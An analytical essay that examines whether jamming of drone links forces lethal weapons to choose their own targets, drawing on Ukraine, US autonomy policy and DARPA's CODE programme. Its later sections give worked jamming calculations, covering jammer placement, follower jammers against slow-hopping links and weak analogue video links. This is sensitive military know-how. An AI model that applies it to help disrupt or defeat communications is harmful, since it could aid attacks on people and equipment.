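# Does communications denial force weapons to become autonomous?

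## The argument and its premises

Most armed drones in use today have a remote human operator who flies them and chooses their targets over a radio, cable or satellite link. Communications denial means cutting or degrading that link by jamming it, destroying the equipment, attacking it through software or withdrawing the service that carries it. A common military argument is that enemies will cut these links, so weapons must be able to choose their targets alone. If the argument holds, an army that insists on a human choosing each target will lose to one that doesn't, and laws or treaties that demand human control are unlikely to last.

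Most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine and Russia each produce several million drones a year (Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*), and jammers that cut the link between drones and their pilots are now ubiquitous on the front lines.

### How a drone loses its operator

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jakub Jajcay, 2025) is a first-hand account by a former Slovak officer who volunteered for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team that flew FPV drones in the Donbas. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft with four propellers, a forward-facing camera and up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The pilot, sometimes ten kilometres away, watches the camera's picture through goggles and steers the drone, usually straight into the target, while a navigator calls out directions.

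Near the target, the drone's video feed breaks up, perhaps because the drone has dropped behind a building that blocks the radio signal or because a jammer has come on. The pilot can no longer see where to steer. If the drone was already pointing at the target, its momentum may carry it in, and pilots sometimes plan for this by climbing first and then aiming. Otherwise the drone is lost.

By Jajcay's count, the team hit the intended target on 43% of its sorties and lost 31% to enemy electronic warfare (military use of the radio spectrum to jam, deceive, detect or locate an opponent). These figures describe one team with cheap analogue radios in one sector with intense fighting, and are now dated. The newsletter Trench Art (2026) reported in July that a technological shift in the months after Jajcay's tour had largely solved the problem.

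The connection that failed is a two-way data link. The uplink carries commands to the drone, and the downlink carries video and status readings back. A jammer transmits noise or false signals on a receiver's frequency so that the receiver cannot make out the wanted signal. Either direction can fail while the other still works. In UNITED24 Media's *Drones Make War Deadlier*, a Ukrainian soldier described a Russian system nicknamed Shtora, or "curtain", which finds the frequency of a drone's video and broadcasts white noise on it. The pilot's screen goes blank even if the drone can still receive commands.

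### Jamming the link and jamming GPS

Navigation denial means blocking or faking the satellite signals, such as GPS, that a drone uses to work out where it is. Unlike communications denial, it leaves the operator's link intact, so a pilot whose drone has lost GPS can still see its video and steer by landmarks or call off the attack.

Jajcay's drones are an unusually clear case of link jamming because, to save money, they had no GPS receiver, compass or inertial navigation. Enemy jammers could bring them down only through the operator's link. A cruise missile on a preset route to a fixed location is the opposite case. Nobody is steering it, so there is no operator's link to cut, but if it relies on GPS, false signals can still send it off course.

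People often confuse automated guidance with automated target selection. The RNT Foundation's *More GNSS Jamming = More AI controlled weapons faster* (2026), a LinkedIn text reposted by a group that campaigns for sturdier navigation signals, describes drones that cope with GPS jamming by comparing the ground below with stored maps, then lock on to targets visually at the end of the flight. It concludes that jamming is producing weapons with the human "completely out of the loop". That doesn't follow, because map matching replaces a GPS receiver and a visual lock replaces the pilot's steering over the final stretch, but a person may still have chosen the target.

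### Who selects the target

Keeping a drone in the air, navigating to the right area, choosing a target and following it are separate functions. A machine can perform some of them while people do the rest. An attack at Borysivka, an occupied Ukrainian village on the Russian border, shows where these functions can be divided.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian attack on some abandoned warehouses where a surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team. A Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary FPV drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. Another pilot, with the call sign Lipa, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone with AI guidance. Lipa and a navigator, Bober, studied one building through the drone's camera, checked it against a digital map and agreed that it was the target. Lipa flipped a switch and the Bumblebee dived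 by itself. It lost its signal on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

On that dive, software flew the drone and tracked the target, which two people had selected before the link broke. Engineers call this onboard steering over the last stretch terminal guidance, and it is the most common use of AI in the drones discussed here. The debate about human control is mainly about selecting targets, and an autopilot that holds a drone level in the wind does not raise that issue. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, who worries about autonomy in drones more generally, told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed".

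US policy draws its main line in the same place. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, includes three definitions that matter here:

- A remotely operated platform is one that an operator actively controls from somewhere else. This is remote control in the ordinary sense.
- A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track them, decide when to fire and home in on them by itself.
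- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It remains autonomous even if a supervisor has the power to override it.

The same glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. So an operator who sends a weapon against three tanks visible on a screen has selected the targets. If the operator instead sends it to destroy any tank of that model in the next valley, the weapon selects the targets and is therefore autonomous.

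The Department of Defense also classifies many "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including some that find their target only after launch. They qualify only if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the chosen targets are the only ones in the seeker's view when it switches on. Such a missile needs no communications link after launch. US policy has therefore long allowed weapons that are out of contact but still attack only targets a person chose.

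In some cases it is unclear whether the person or the software chooses the target. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Hunder about a guidance system trained on images of objects such as cars and motorcycles. If Mex sets an aiming point while still two or three kilometres from a car, the software adjusts the aim to the car. Mex has more or less chosen the vehicle, so this is a small correction when the car is alone on an empty road, but when several vehicles are close together it could determine which one is hit.

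International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate even the American terms. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes that the new version cover command software that assigns targets as well as the weapons that strike them. This would count more things as weapons but keep the test of who selects the targets.

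### The four premises

With these terms in place, the argument from communications denial comes down to four claims.

1. A capable enemy will cut the link between a weapon and its operator.
2. No affordable link will survive well enough to prevent this.
3. A weapon without a link is useless unless it selects its own targets.
4. The side that accepts this will beat the side that does not, so a rule requiring human control cannot last.

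The conclusion needs all four premises. If an affordable link survives, the operator can keep choosing targets. A weapon that is useful against a target someone chose earlier doesn't have to select its own when the link is lost.

The strength of the first claim depends on when and where the link is lost. At Borysivka it was lost during the final dive, after the decision to strike. Losing the link a minute after launch is a much bigger problem, and an intermittent link falls somewhere in between. "The enemy will jam us" could describe any of these cases.

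The second claim is partly about money. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. At that scale, a jam-resistant radio that costs several times as much as the rest of the drone is little help. Changes in prices and designs can make the claim stronger or weaker.

The third claim looks weakest, at least as advocates usually put it. The Bumblebee was not useless without a link at the end, and neither is a cruise missile or a homing missile fired at a particular aircraft. In each case a person chose the target while that was still possible. The claim is stronger when nobody can choose a target beforehand. For example, a drone sent behind enemy lines to look for trucks that no one has yet seen may lose contact before it finds any. It can then give up the attack, wait for contact to return, or choose a truck itself. A large part of the dispute is about how much of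 war looks like this.

The fourth claim is a forecast, and it depends on the size of the advantage. A rule that prevents a few strikes a month might well survive a war, but one that makes an army lose the front line probably would not. The rules at risk are ones like Ukraine's stated position, which Hunder reports, that a human must make any decision to strike, and the international limits or bans that campaigners are asking for. The United States has no such rule. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in Defense Department policy. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", plus a senior review for most autonomous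 weapons.

### Who makes the argument

In the 2010s the argument was mostly a prediction. American forces had flown armed drones for years over countries that could neither shoot them down nor jam them, and defence officials did not expect this to last. Kelsey Atherton, writing for the trade publication C4ISRNET in 2018, quoted Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, who expected congestion and "probably effective interference by the adversary" on future battlefields. Kott described teleoperation as a challenge rather than an impossibility. The article concluded that poor links would push people from piloting machines to supervising them through small messages. A research programme of the time at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, likewise planned for a limited link rather than none.

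A more forceful version had already appeared in June 2018, in *Letting Go of the Loop*, a Naval War College student paper by a US Air Force major (Heins 2018). Heins told commanders that they must give up some control to machines or face more effective weapons in enemy hands, which is the fourth premise almost word for word. But Heins bases this mainly on the speed of machine decisions and the low cost of drone swarms, and relies little on jammed links.

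With the war in Ukraine, writers began to describe the prediction as something already happening. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, complained that Western militaries were still debating the meaning of autonomy while Russia and China built machines that need neither GPS nor data links. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, argue that today's unmanned systems share one critical weakness, "the tether", because they depend on a continuous link to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. Without it, "most of these systems become scrap". They propose a machine that takes a goal and works out everything else, from the route to the choice of target. This would automate all four functions, though losing the link may require automating only one or two.

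*The Autonomous Battlefield* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) gives the shortest statement of the whole argument. It opens with electronic warfare severing the links between operators and machines in Ukraine, and within a paragraph concludes that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose."

That essay counts a weapon as autonomous once it no longer needs a human at the controls, for instance because jamming has cut the link and onboard programming has taken over. By that definition the Bumblebee at Borysivka was autonomous, but under the American directive it was semi-autonomous, because Lipa and Bober had picked the building. A reader who confuses the two meanings can take evidence that drones fly on without a pilot as evidence that they choose targets without one. The essay also argues for the stronger kind of autonomy, in which the weapon chooses its own targets. It imagines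 a commander who authorises attacks on enemy armoured vehicles moving within a set corridor. This order describes a class of target, so a weapon that carried it out alone would be autonomous in the American sense as well.

The other is an example that counts against the essay's first premise. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned ground and air systems. Pilots in separate places controlled all of them by hand over shared video. The brigade lost no machines to Russian jamming, which *The Autonomous Battlefield* attributes to careful planning and disciplined communications. The attack shows that a capable enemy doesn't always manage to cut the links between pilots and their machines. But one well-prepared assault doesn't show that links survive jamming in general, and the same essay reports that Ukrainian operators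 routinely launch drones whose links they expect to lose within minutes.

### Speed and manpower

Two other arguments for autonomous weapons often appear alongside this one. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, writes that AI drones could reduce the need for human operators and speed up decisions, and it lists these benefits separately from getting past jamming.

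The speed argument holds that people are too slow. CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, warns that competition will probably end in war "executed at machine speed and beyond human control". In Heins's account, an enemy automates killing to act faster than American commanders can respond, which forces those commanders to automate too. This argument doesn't depend on jamming, because people would be just as slow with a perfect link to every weapon. The US Department of Defense already allows for the problem by waiving its senior review for supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the weapons select only equipment, not people, as targets.

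The manpower argument is about how many people it takes to fly a drone. According to CSIS, it takes three to six people to hit one target with one FPV drone, counting the pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. A perfect communications link would not reduce that number, but automating takeoff, navigation and the final approach might, and a person could still select every target.

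The sentence from *Foreign Affairs* mixes these together. "Waits for human approval" is a complaint about delay, and approval can take too long even when the link works perfectly. Records of jammed drones in Ukraine help show whether links survive, but they don't show that the people who still had a picture were too slow to use it or too few in number.

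## What a human decision needs from a link

A person can decide on an attack without flying the weapon. An FPV pilot steers by live video until the drone hits something, while an officer who picks a cruise missile's target before launch may have no further contact with the missile. Between these extremes, someone may approve a target from a still picture, send a single go-ahead, or keep the ability to call off the attack. "A human decides" can mean any of these, and each places very different demands on the data link.

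Armies publish little about the links in their weapons, so some of the figures here are civilian. ETSI's *TS 122 125* (2024), a standard for controlling drones over mobile-phone networks, gives figures for the link needed to steer one. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, estimates that a still picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes is enough to show a military vehicle and its surroundings. An order to attack or turn back can be as short as 256 bits, including a code that proves who sent it.

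| What the person does | Data the link must carry | Delay it can tolerate | How long it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers by live video to impact | 4 megabits per second of video, about 5 kilobits per second of commands | 0.14 seconds for video, 0.04 for commands | The whole flight, except perhaps the last moment |
| Approves a target from a still picture | 80 to 160 kilobits per picture, plus a short reply | Seconds, or minutes if the weapon can circle | Long enough for one picture and one answer |
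| Gives or withholds a go-ahead | A few hundred bits | As long as the target remains where the person last saw it, or the weapon can track it | One brief contact |
| Recalls or aborts | A few hundred bits, plus new pictures if the person is to see a reason | Less than the time left before impact | Until the last moment when an abort still works |
| Chooses the target before launch | None | Does not apply | Not at all |

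### Steering by live video

Most of the data on the link is video. A typical steering command in ETSI's standard is 24 bytes, and the controller sends one every 40 milliseconds, which comes to 4.8 kilobits per second before headers and security data. The video needs more than 800 times as much. *Communications Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Abdalla and Marojevic, 2020) explains that the limit on video delay is so tight because video is the pilot's only way to follow the flight once the drone is out of sight. If the pilot can see the drone directly, the standard allows video at 2 megabits per second with a delay of one second.

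Other sources give similar or higher rates. *High Definition, Low Delay, SDR-Based Video Transmission in UAV Applications*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, puts compressed video at 2.2 megabits per second for 640 by 480 pixels and 6.6 for 1280 by 720. The American Predator drone's direct radio link ran at 4.5 megabits per second, according to a document hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. *Analyzing Real-time Video Delivery over Cellular Networks for Remote Piloting Aerial Vehicles* (Baltaci, Cech and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 10 to 100 megabits per second for civilian aircraft. An army can accept a much worse picture on a drone it intends to crash.

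Delay matters as much as data rate. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) ran 180 trials in which software steered a simulated car at 30 kilometres an hour using delayed video. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the car completed its routes every time. At 225 milliseconds it completed fewer than half, because late corrections made it swing from side to side. A human pilot can anticipate in ways this simple controller could not, so the threshold may differ for an FPV drone. Good equipment leaves some margin. Model Aviation's *Digital FPV is here* gives a best-case delay of 25 to 35 milliseconds for one hobby video system.

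A pilot can't get around the data limit by steering from a slow series of stills. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) reviews a study of a first-person shooting game in which players did up to seven times worse at 4 frames per second than at 30. In a study of underwater robots, performance fell considerably when the frame rate dropped below 5 per second. Sending 20-kilobyte stills four or five times a second would take 640 to 800 kilobits per second. Video compression can reduce that rate, but it is still high for a link under attack.

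### CODE and the 50-kilobit link

In the mid-2010s DARPA started Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme designed to work over a much lower-bandwidth link. According to DARPA's programme summary, *CODE*, most drones then needed continuous control by a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts. The programme aimed to let one person command a group of aircraft where an enemy was contesting the radio spectrum. The aircraft would divide up the work and recommend actions, which a mission supervisor would approve or disapprove.

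Scharre reports that the technical specifications required developers to plan for no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the human commander, about the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997. The bandwidth available under actual jamming depends on the radios, the distances and the power on each side.

Live video at 4 megabits per second would need 80 such links. A 20-kilobyte picture is 160 kilobits and takes 3.2 seconds to send. The 256-bit reply takes about 5 milliseconds if the uplink is equally fast. Headers and error correction add to both figures, but even a reply ten times as long would take a twentieth of a second. The exchange therefore takes less than four seconds, plus the time the person spends thinking. Live video for a ten-minute flight would total 2.4 gigabits, 15,000 times as much data as the picture.

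Scharre concludes that a person needs very little bandwidth to authorise targets. The pictures may look fuzzy, but an untrained viewer can still make out trucks or military vehicles. Scharre describes a May 2016 video of CODE's control screen that shows how this might work. The operator tells a group of aircraft to search a box on the map and destroy the anti-aircraft weapons inside it. The group finds an object that the software identifies, with 90% confidence, as an SA-12 missile system, and sends a photo with a diagram of the expected damage. A hospital lies just outside the damage area. The operator checks the plan and clicks "Yes".

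DARPA's flight tests went further and cut the link. *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (DARPA, 2018) describes three weeks of tests at Yuma, Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human commander gave the aircraft their objectives and supervised them at first, but they then operated without communications or GPS for extended periods. In a simulated battle, they kept searching for and attacking targets, including "pop-up" targets that were not in the original plan. DARPA (2019) reports that in the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigershark drones and up to 14 simulated aircraft flew four runs against virtual targets. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for. The Navy then took over the programme.

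Neither announcement includes the data rates in these runs or how often the aircraft picked a wrong target. So the tests are weak evidence on whether a supervisor can judge well from snapshots. They are better evidence that a group of drones can continue a mission alone, at least in a simulation.

CODE also did not require its users to approve every target. Scharre describes another video in which some of the aircraft divert to a pop-up target while the commander only supervises, and he concludes that the programme did not rule out autonomous weapons. Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible, told Scharre that the choice would depend on the rules of engagement. Tousley expected jamming, but not "everywhere, all the time", and still wanted "some low data rate" to keep a person involved.

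### Short orders and early choices

The US Navy has tested having a person approve a cruise missile strike from a still photo. Aerospace Testing International reports that a Tomahawk launched from the destroyer USS Gridley took a photo with its onboard camera and sent it by satellite to a headquarters in Bahrain. The missile circled while it waited. According to Warrior Maven, a controller confirmed that the photo showed a target and sent back its coordinates, and the missile then attacked it. The target was on San Nicolas Island, off California, so the decision came from the other side of the world. Neither account mentions jamming, so the test shows that the procedure works, but not that it would work if an enemy jammed the link.

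A go-ahead can take much less data than this exchange. If another aircraft is already watching the target, the person doesn't need a picture from the weapon and only has to send an order. The Tomahawk Block IV, in service since 2004, can switch in flight to any of 15 alternate targets stored on board, according to NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command. Four bits are enough to identify one of them, so a 256-bit message could use the other 252 to prove that the order is genuine.

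Recall orders are equally short but harder to rely on, and even a successful recall does not amount to choosing the target. The Switchblade is a small American missile that can circle before it attacks. *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020) reports AeroVironment's claim that an operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort at any time, then attack the same target or another one later. This requires the link to last until just before impact, when the weapon may be closest to enemy jammers. Someone also has to see the reason for aborting, which usually requires new pictures.

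If a person chooses the target before launch, the weapon can carry out that decision without a link. Scharre describes a Lockheed Martin video about its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). In the video, a satellite finds a group of enemy ships, and a sailor launches missiles at a particular cruiser. The missiles then lose both communications and GPS. They steer around unexpected defences, detect five objects near the cruiser's expected position, narrow these to three, and identify the cruiser. Scharre counts this as a human decision because the software is looking for a ship that a person has already chosen.

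A person can therefore keep control of a weapon without steering it continuously. Even ETSI's civilian standard allows link interruptions of 30 seconds in one direction and 300 seconds in the other for drones that fly a preset route. But without continuous steering, the weapon has to fly, navigate and usually track a target by itself. A weak link creates pressure to automate those functions long before it creates pressure to automate the choice of target.

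### When a brief decision is not enough

A still picture may show a truck but not whose it is or who is inside. Radar pictures can be worse. Scharre writes that grainy images of tanks or parked aircraft are often near the limit of what people can recognise. CODE's planners partly addressed this by letting the supervisor tell the aircraft to collect more data, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA Announces Research Program for Collaborative UAS Software* (2015). At 50 kilobits per second, nine more 20-kilobyte pictures would take about half a minute to send, and a single sharp picture of one megabit would take 20 seconds.

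A few fuzzy stills are probably enough for a fixed site, which analysts can study beforehand using better images, and often for a warship or a tank. They may not be enough for a pickup truck that could belong to either a soldier or a farmer. They usually aren't enough for an individual person, because they are a poor way to tell whether someone is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. Advocates of autonomy have a fair point here, since software on the drone has the camera's full video and the distant supervisor does not, but the video only helps if the software can interpret it. Scharre judged in 2018 that military recognition software was far worse than people at picking objects out of clutter, though he noted rapid gains in computer vision.

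Targets also move while the picture is being transmitted. A vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour covers 53 metres in 3.2 seconds, and about 220 metres if the supervisor takes another ten seconds to decide. A weapon aimed at the old position would miss. If the drone tracks the vehicle with its camera, the approval still applies to the same object, and the delay does little harm. Tracking fails when the vehicle disappears under trees or mixes with similar ones, or when a person walks into a crowded building. Fixed sites don't have this problem. A ship at 30 knots moves only about 50 metres in 3.2 seconds, much less than the length of a destroyer.

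Delay is a bigger problem for ships when the sailor chooses the target before launch. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, a ship at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. If it is the only ship there, the sailor's choice still determines what the missile hits. If there are several similar ships, the result depends on the matching software, and Lockheed Martin's video does not explain how it works. One position report five minutes before arrival would shrink the circle to about 67 square kilometres. Sending it would take 16 milliseconds at ETSI's message size of 100 bytes and CODE's data rate.

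The one objection that applies fully to fixed sites is that civilians may arrive after the approval. For example, a bus could drive onto a bridge a minute after someone approves an attack on it. Approving late, when the weapon is already circling nearby, shortens the period of risk. A recall order can address the remaining risk, but only if the new picture reaches the operator and the order reaches the weapon. At Borysivka, the Bumblebee lost its signal during the dive, when a recall would have mattered most.

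An army with an unreliable link can't guarantee control up to the moment of impact. If it must be able to stop an attack at the last second, that rules out some attacks on sites in towns, and on vehicles or people near civilians. This matters less when the target is a warship at sea. Even without control up to impact, a human may still have chosen the target, just as a person decides where to fire an artillery shell that nobody can recall.

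Software might reduce this risk without choosing any targets. Seapower's *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munitions* describes newer Switchblades with onboard vision that can classify people, vehicles and ships even when communications are poor. Similar software could cancel an attack that a person had ordered if it detected people who weren't there before.

Approval can also become a reflex. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". This is a diplomatic argument rather than a measurement, but the worry is reasonable. At 50 kilobits per second, a supervisor could receive more than 1,100 pictures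 an hour, far too many to consider properly.

A better link would not solve this, because the shortage is of human attention. An army could limit how many attacks each supervisor approves or add more supervisors, although that would give up some of the manpower savings CODE was meant to provide. The problem is smallest for attacks on fixed sites and ships, which are usually few enough for staff to examine each one. It is much more serious for attacks on vehicles and people along a busy front, where one supervisor could face a long queue of requests.

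## How jamming works and what resists it

A jammer rarely blocks a link completely. It adds noise at the receiver, which then needs more time or spectrum to make out each bit. One second of live video at 4 megabits per second contains about 15,000 times as much data as a 256-bit attack order, so the order may still get through when jamming makes piloting by video impossible.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

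A jammer's success depends mainly on how strong its signal is at the receiver compared with the wanted signal. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S. They usually give it in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means ten times, 20 dB a hundred times and 30 dB a thousand times.

The strength of each signal on arrival depends on the transmitter's power, the antennas and the distance. An antenna's gain measures how much it concentrates power in one direction, compared with an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. In free space, with no ground or obstacles nearby, a signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. The ratio is therefore:

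J/S = (jammer's power × gain ÷ distance²) ÷ (sender's power × gain ÷ distance²)

Doubling the jammer's power doubles the ratio, but halving its distance from the receiver quadruples it, so a weak jammer near the receiver can be more effective than a powerful one far away.

Jamming affects only receivers, as the textbook *EW 102* explains, and a drone's data link has two. To block commands, the jamming signal has to reach the uplink receiver on the drone. To block video, it has to reach the downlink receiver at the operator's ground station, perhaps ten kilometres away. A jammer beside the target is therefore well placed to block commands but poorly placed to block video.

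The sender can also overpower the jammer by moving closer to the receiver, which engineers call burning through. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, works through a case with two 5-watt radios on the ground, 3 kilometres apart, and an 8-watt jammer 4 kilometres from one of them. The jamming reaches that radio at twice the strength of the wanted signal. If the radios move to 2.5 kilometres apart, the two signals are equally strong, and at shorter distances the wanted signal is stronger. Warrington warns that a jamming crew who don't know how far apart the radios are may wrongly report that they have cut the link.

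### A worked example

Suppose an operator and a drone are 10 kilometres apart in free space, and each transmits with 1 watt. A 10-watt jammer sits 500 metres beyond the drone on the same line, 10.5 kilometres from the operator. All the antennas radiate equally in every direction.

The jammer transmits with ten times the operator's power and is 20 times closer to the drone, so its signal at the drone is 10 × 20², or 4,000, times stronger than the operator's (36 dB). The jammer also has ten times the drone's power, but it is slightly further from the operator than the drone is, so its signal at the operator is only about 9 times stronger than the drone's (just under 10 dB).

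A receiver can pick out a signal much weaker than the jamming if the sender spreads each bit over more spectrum than it needs. The receiver has the spreading pattern and uses it to add up the pieces of each bit. The jamming doesn't fit the pattern, so most of it averages out. This benefit, called processing gain, equals the bandwidth divided by the data rate. A link that sends 500 bits per second over 20 megahertz has a processing gain of 40,000.

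The signal also needs some margin over the remaining noise, or too many bits will be wrong. Ghashghai (2004), in *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, uses margins of 10 to 12 dB. With a margin of 10 dB, or ten times, the highest data rate that survives is:

Data rate = bandwidth ÷ (10 × J/S)

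Over 20 megahertz, the uplink in this example can carry 500 bits per second and the downlink about 220 kilobits per second. The same formula gives the rates at other points on the drone's flight towards the jammer:

| Drone's distance from the jammer | Uplink J/S | Uplink data rate | Downlink J/S | Downlink data rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 12 | 165 kilobits per second | 2.7 | 730 kilobits per second |
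| 2 km | 180 | 11 kilobits per second | 6.6 | 305 kilobits per second |
| 500 m | 4,000 | 500 bits per second | 9.1 | 220 kilobits per second |
| 100 m | 108,000 | 18 bits per second | 9.8 | 204 kilobits per second |

Live piloting fails at every distance in the table because the downlink never reaches the 4 megabits per second the video needs. Steering commands, at 4.8 kilobits per second, get through until the drone is about 1.4 kilometres from the jammer.

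At 500 metres, a person could still approve a target, because the drone needs about 0.7 seconds to send a 20-kilobyte picture and the operator needs about 0.5 seconds to send back a 256-bit signed order. The downlink is more than four times as fast as the 50 kilobits per second that CODE's developers had to plan for.

A recall is much less certain, because at 100 metres from the jammer the same 256-bit order takes 14 seconds, and the drone would probably have hit its target by then.

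### What the example leaves out

The free-space formula overstates how strongly a jammer on the ground reaches an operator who is also on the ground. Near the ground, a signal interferes with its own reflection, so Warrington uses a standard formula in which strength falls with the fourth power of distance and rises with the square of each antenna's height. If the operator's and jammer's antennas are both 2 metres above flat ground and the drone is flying at a height of 100 metres, the drone's signal reaches the operator about 300 times as strong as the jamming. The jammer would then hardly affect the downlink, and live video could get through. A hill between the jammer and the operator would help the downlink even more.

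Low flight removes most of that advantage. If the drone drops from 100 metres to 5, its signal at the operator becomes 400 times weaker, and the jamming is slightly stronger than the video. The operator's commands to the drone weaken by the same factor, while the nearby jammer's signal weakens much less. If the drone then goes behind a building, it can lose the link without any jamming.

More jammers would slow the uplink further. Ten of them, each 500 metres from the drone, would cut it from 500 bits per second to 50, and the 256-bit order would then take about five seconds to send. An enemy can also place a jammer near the operator, or carry one on a drone with a line of sight to the ground station. In either case, distance and terrain no longer protect the downlink.

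Cheap radios do worse than the example because many of them don't spread their video signal. An analogue video link with no processing gain would need a signal well above the jamming, so a J/S of 9 would ruin the picture. Many cheap drones also use unlicensed frequencies that an enemy can easily predict. Tuddenham (2026) writes in *Jam Wars* that short-range links of this kind are easier to detect and disrupt.

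Some jammers imitate a link's own messages instead of relying on noise, either to confuse the two radios or to take over the drone (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*). A code that proves who sent each order stops the drone from obeying forged ones, but it doesn't help genuine orders arrive.

### Spreading the signal and changing frequency

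Radios spread a signal in two main ways. In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the sender combines each bit with a fast code that looks random, so the signal fills the whole band all the time. In frequency hopping, the sender uses one narrow channel at a time and keeps switching channels in an order that only the two radios know.

Hopping forces the jammer to choose between covering the whole band weakly and covering part of it strongly. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a paper on a radio receiver for drones, compares four kinds of jammer against a link that hops among eight channels:

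- A barrage jammer covers the whole band and hits every burst, but it has to divide its power among all eight channels.
- A jammer fixed on a quarter of the band hits a quarter of the bursts.
- A sweeping jammer, which moves through the channels without knowing the pattern, hits about 12%.
- A follower listens for the signal and jams whichever channel it finds. Its success depends on how fast it reacts and how long the link stays on each channel.

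If a jammer hits only an eighth or a quarter of the bursts, the radios can usually recover the message by adding redundant data, which slows the link but doesn't break it.

A follower is more dangerous, and distance gives little protection from it. In the worked example, the path from the operator to the drone via the jammer is one kilometre longer than the direct path, which adds only 3.3 microseconds. The link has to change channel before the jammer can detect the burst, retune and transmit. The link in *Ultra-CAN* stays on a channel for 10 to 160 microseconds.

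Ordinary drones may hop much more slowly. *LEMMO* (2026) describes software that analyses radio signals. In one example, the software found a drone's control link hopping across about 54 megahertz near 2.4 gigahertz. Each burst lasted about 2.2 milliseconds, long enough for a fast follower jammer to find it and jam most of it. The drone's video stayed on one channel about 10 megahertz wide, where a jammer could concentrate all its power. On a drone like this, the video link would be easier to jam than the control link, even though it needs to carry more data.

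Spreading and hopping add little weight. Sharifi and colleagues rate both as highly suitable for small drones because they need little computing power or extra hardware. Their main drawbacks are that they use more spectrum and lower the data rate. A link carrying 4 megabits per second of video against a J/S of 9 would have to spread over about 360 megahertz, 18 times the bandwidth in the example. A front with hundreds of drones in the air doesn't have that much spectrum for each of them.

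Many military links therefore slow down when someone jams them. The Common Data Link, which American surveillance aircraft use to send down images, can drop from 274 megabits per second to 10. According to Ghashghai, this improves its margin against jamming by about 14 dB, or a factor of about 25. That is still fast enough for live video, but the link was built for aircraft like the U-2, which have far larger antennas and more power than a small drone.

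Hopping over a wider range of frequencies also helps, because the jammer has to cover all of them. Ira Hughes of Doodle Labs, which makes drone radios, told Tuddenham that a radio should keep looking for clear frequencies and choose among them at random, so a jammer can't anticipate the next one. This requires more capable radios and antennas that work over a wider range.

### Directional antennas and null steering

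A directional antenna sends more power towards the receiver and, when receiving, picks up less from other directions. L3Harris' *9.5" Directional Antenna* (2025) is a product sheet for a 24-centimetre aircraft antenna that works at around 15 gigahertz and has a gain of 26 dB, a factor of about 400. At 2.4 gigahertz, where many small drones operate, a dish with the same gain would be about 1.5 metres wide.

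A dish that size is far too big for an FPV drone, but an operator could set one up on the ground. In the worked example, it would raise the uplink from 500 bits per second to 200 kilobits per second, easily enough for steering commands. The dish has to keep pointing at the drone, so it needs motors or someone to turn it. Both the dish and an operator who has to stay beside it are conspicuous.

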